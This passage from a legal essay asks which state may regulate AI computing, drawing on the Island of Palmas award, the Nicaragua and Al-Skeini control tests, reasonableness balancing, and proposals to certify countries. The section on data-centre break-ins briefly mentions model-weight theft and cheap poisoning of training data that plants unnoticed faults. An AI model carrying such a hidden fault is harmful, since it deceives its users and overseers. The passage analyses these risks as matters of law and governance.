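The analogy is weakest here, because only the host states have exclusive powers, namely sovereignty over the land and the enforcement power that goes with it. Huber distinguished territory from places such as the high seas, where any state can perform the functions of a state. AI regulation is closer to the situation on the high seas. JURIST gives the example of an American satellite that remains under American control while Indian or European data protection law applies to the files on it.

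Hollis (2012), in *Stewardship Versus Sovereignty?*, makes a related point about cyberspace. International law usually divides territory through sovereignty, but it has a range of other ways to regulate resources. He suggests starting with the behaviour that states want to encourage or prohibit, rather than with what to call the thing they are regulating.

#### Which state does best

Host states do best overall, especially on continuity, protest and exclusivity. A home state's main strength is its long record of giving orders to particular companies. The supplier state does best on identifying its object and publishing its rules. The market state has a clear date because a product goes on sale on a particular day.

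The host state's success under Huber's conditions is limited evidence that it should regulate computing, because he developed them for land and applying them here largely decides the answer in advance. It would also leave many countries without a claim. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, researchers who examined 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, found AI chips in only 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training. People in other countries also use AI models and can be harmed by them. A market state can base its jurisdiction on that harm, but the harm does not count under Huber's conditions.

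### Objections to the analogy

Several states can regulate the same company, whereas normally only one can own an island. A defender of the analogy can reply that a company sometimes cannot obey two states at once. Norway might order the Canadian operator to keep the logs of a training run for an investigation, while France orders it to delete them because they contain personal data. Someone has to decide which order prevails, and could reasonably consider which state has actually been supervising the operator.

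That reply justifies using Huber's ranking as a tie-break, but not as a general rule. Huber wrote in the Permanent Court of Arbitration award that law has "the object of assuring the coexistence of different interests". He let one interest prevail only because the two states could not both have sovereignty. Where a company can comply with both Norwegian and French rules, his reasoning supports keeping both.

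A second difficulty is that control by a company is not control by its government. Huber treated the Dutch East India Company's acts as those of the Dutch state, which may resolve this difficulty. A modern government could also give its companies public powers. If Canada empowered the operator by law to inspect customers' work and suspend dangerous training runs, the operator's inspections might count as Canadian acts of government.

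But Canada would then also be responsible under international law if the operator misused those powers. A company exercising Canadian public authority in a Norwegian hall would need Norway's consent, as Canadian inspectors would. A home state could therefore strengthen its claim this way mainly where the host had already agreed to share authority.

#### A race for control

Rewarding control might encourage governments to seize it. They are already competing to build their own computing infrastructure. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, cites a count of nearly 130 national projects in more than 50 countries to develop AI free from foreign control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a Canadian strategy that presents domestic infrastructure as the only way to keep the country competitive and independent. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty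 Offerings* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies selling "sovereignty" products to meet this demand.

Under a Palmas test for compute, a state that gained control of compute would also gain legal authority over it. A supplier state might require a remote off switch in every chip, and a host state might take over a foreign company's data centre. Huber's critical date discourages such moves only once a dispute has begun, so a government that expected a dispute would have a reason to act before it started.

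A tribunal could reduce this danger by counting inspections and licences but not seizures or hidden switches. Governments would then compete to supervise data centres, which would be welcome. The distinction would sometimes be hard to make, because a state that nationalises a data centre under a published law has seized it, but has done so openly and as a government. The police can take over a data centre within hours, whereas Dutch rule over Palmas developed over two centuries.

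#### The speed of change

Huber required only enough time for a rival to find out what was happening, so the speed at which AI changes is less of a problem than critics might suggest, even if it prevents any long usage from forming. China evidently needed no more than a day or two to find out about the chip rule. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the ICJ also accepted that a new customary rule can form quickly if states' practice is widespread and almost uniform.

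Speed causes more trouble because the activity being governed changes. The Dutch taxed the same island every year, but a government that has spent three years measuring the compute used for training may find that most of the risk now comes from running finished models, perhaps in a different country. Its record of regulation would be genuine but would no longer concern the activity in dispute.

### Other tests of effective control

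Two established tests called "effective control" determine when a state is responsible for what happens. They don't determine which state has the right to regulate, so they are not better suited to AI, even though neither is about owning land.

One legal test of control is used to attribute conduct to a state. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting the government of Nicaragua, and helped to choose their targets. The ICJ held in 1986 that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses. To establish that responsibility, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

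The Court used the same test in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It had to decide whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The Court rejected the looser standard of "overall control", which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used, and held that the killings were not Serbia's acts. But it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over those forces and failed to use it.

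Suppose someone uses a model in the Norwegian data centre to break into a Brazilian hospital's network. Brazil could not hold the United States responsible merely because it had licensed the chips, or Canada merely because it regulated the operator. Brazil would have to show that one of them had directed or controlled that particular attack, and even control of nearly all the world's advanced chips would not by itself meet this standard.

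The ruling on prevention is the more interesting model for AI, because a home state often has influence over a company without directing what it does. However, the Court based the duty to prevent on the Genocide Convention and said it was not deciding what other treaties require, so the ruling does not set a general rule.

The other test concerns human rights duties abroad. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), relatives of six Iraqis who died in Basra in 2003, during the British occupation, brought a claim against Britain. The European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had taken over some of a government's normal powers there, particularly responsibility for security. Its soldiers therefore had authority and control over the people killed in their operations, and Britain had to investigate the deaths properly. A state can also have such duties where its army effectively controls an area, as Turkey's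 does in northern Cyprus.

Neither situation gives the foreign state title. Britain had duties to people in Basra, but the city remained Iraqi. The local state also keeps its sovereignty when it loses control. Berkes (2019) argues that a state that no longer controls part of its territory may still exercise its sovereignty there, including over cyberspace, and that human rights law presumes it still has jurisdiction over the whole country.

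If foreign soldiers occupied the Norwegian hall and detained its technicians, the soldiers' government would owe those technicians human rights duties. It is doubtful whether a government that could only switch off the chips remotely would have similar duties, since it would control only machines.

### Reasonableness and the balancing of interests

American courts have tried a method for cases in which two or more states can regulate the same conduct. In *Timberlane* (1976), an Oregon timber company accused Bank of America and others of conspiring to keep it out of the lumber business in Honduras. The appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether the alleged conspiracy affected American trade, and also to weigh matters such as the conflict with Honduran law, the parties' nationality, and the importance of the conduct in the United States compared with the conduct abroad.

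The 1987 edition of the American summary of foreign relations law turned this into a broader rule. It listed considerations including the activity's link to the regulating state's territory, the importance of the regulation, people's justified expectations, and other states' interests. If two states' reasonable rules conflicted, the state with the clearly weaker interest was to defer.

This method suits compute better than Huber's conditions in one respect, because it can take account of a Brazilian patient harmed by a model in Norway. Its weakness is that nobody knows how much each consideration should count. If the United States ordered the Canadian operator to stop serving its French customer, the order would look unreasonable, because the activity is in Norway, neither company is American, and both expected to follow Norwegian law. But if the customer were designing a biological weapon,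 the American security interest might outweigh all of that. An American judge would decide, and the method would allow either answer.

In *Laker Airways* (1984), another American appeals court doubted that judges could balance interests neutrally. It noted that courts using the method had not declined jurisdiction in any case where the United States had more than a minimal interest. In *Empagran* (2004), a case about an international vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court rejected case-by-case balancing as "too complex to prove workable". But it presumed that Congress did not want to interfere unreasonably with other countries' authority, so it still read the competition statute narrowly and held that foreign buyers could not sue in America over harm that was independent of the cartel's effects there.

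The current edition of the summary keeps reasonableness as a guide to reading American statutes. It could help the operator if an American law was unclear about whether it applied in Norway. It would help much less against the new chip rule, which expressly covers data centres abroad.

### Break-ins at data centres

A host state's sovereignty matters most directly when a foreign government breaks into a data centre over the internet. As Kurosaki explains, states disagree about when this is unlawful. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another state's territory as a violation of sovereignty. Most Western governments see a violation only if the access also causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States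 has avoided a clear position.

Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argues that AI makes the British and American positions hard to maintain. Both governments want to remain free to spy, but they also describe AI computing or model weights as vital to national security. If a foreign agency steals weights, the data centre keeps working, so the theft causes none of the damage that most Western governments require. Poisoned training data can give a model a fault that nobody notices for months. He cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned part of the data behind major models for as little as $60.

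Without a violation, the victim state may not take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use against a wrongdoer. It could still impose ordinary sanctions or prosecute the hackers.

Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. He argues that a state does not weaken a rule by breaking it if it denies the breach, which is a good answer to the objection that China and Russia break the rule they claim to support. He is less convincing about the direction of the law, because his evidence is mostly official statements. He acknowledges that a majority cannot create custom by voting and that the practice of the most affected states matters. The United States and Britain are surely among those states, and neither has adopted the stricter rule.

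That rule would strengthen host states. If a foreign agency copied the French developer's weights from the Norwegian data centre, it would violate Norway's sovereignty, although the developer would bear most of the loss. France would have to find another legal basis for its own claim or rely on Norway to complain.

The rule would also reopen the argument about the Dublin emails. If Canada ordered the operator to copy the weights from Norway to Toronto, the operator would have the right passwords, but Norway would not have agreed. Governments that support the stricter rule will have to decide whether such copying counts as unauthorised access by a state. France may find this awkward, because the EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets French judges order companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

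### Certifying whole countries

Governments could also agree on what every state must do about the AI developed on its territory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models, by checking whether each country's oversight met agreed minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so a country with advanced laboratories would not have to open them to foreign inspectors.

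Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards. It downgraded Mexico's rating in 2021, and no Mexican airline, however safe, could add new flights to the United States until it restored the rating in 2023.

The AI proposal relies on trade in a similar way. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. This would remove much of the usual temptation to leave enforcement to others.

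Like Huber's approach, certification would require a state to show that it really supervises what happens on its territory. Huber could award the island to only one state, but certification would grant access to markets and chips instead of exclusive authority, so Norway, Canada and France could all pass. The system would work best if every state did.

The proposal would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car or a medicine which model helped design it. Certified states might also be unwilling to cut off a country as important as the United States or China. If a training run were divided among three countries, the members would have to decide whether one uncertified host was enough to exclude the finished model. The proposal also leaves out military AI, and a government could move a sensitive project into that category.

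No such organisation exists yet. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither certifies countries. Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group of states might have to begin. One possible group is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. Kurosaki reports that it has 24 signatories, including Britain, Japan and Australia, which have promised to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The promise includes no common standard for supervising AI developers.

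Agreeing on such a standard would take work even among countries with similar aims. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the general-purpose models their rules cover. Fifteen of these describe the models in words or by the kind of content they produce, while only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. An international organisation could not certify these countries against one standard until they agreed on which models that standard covered.
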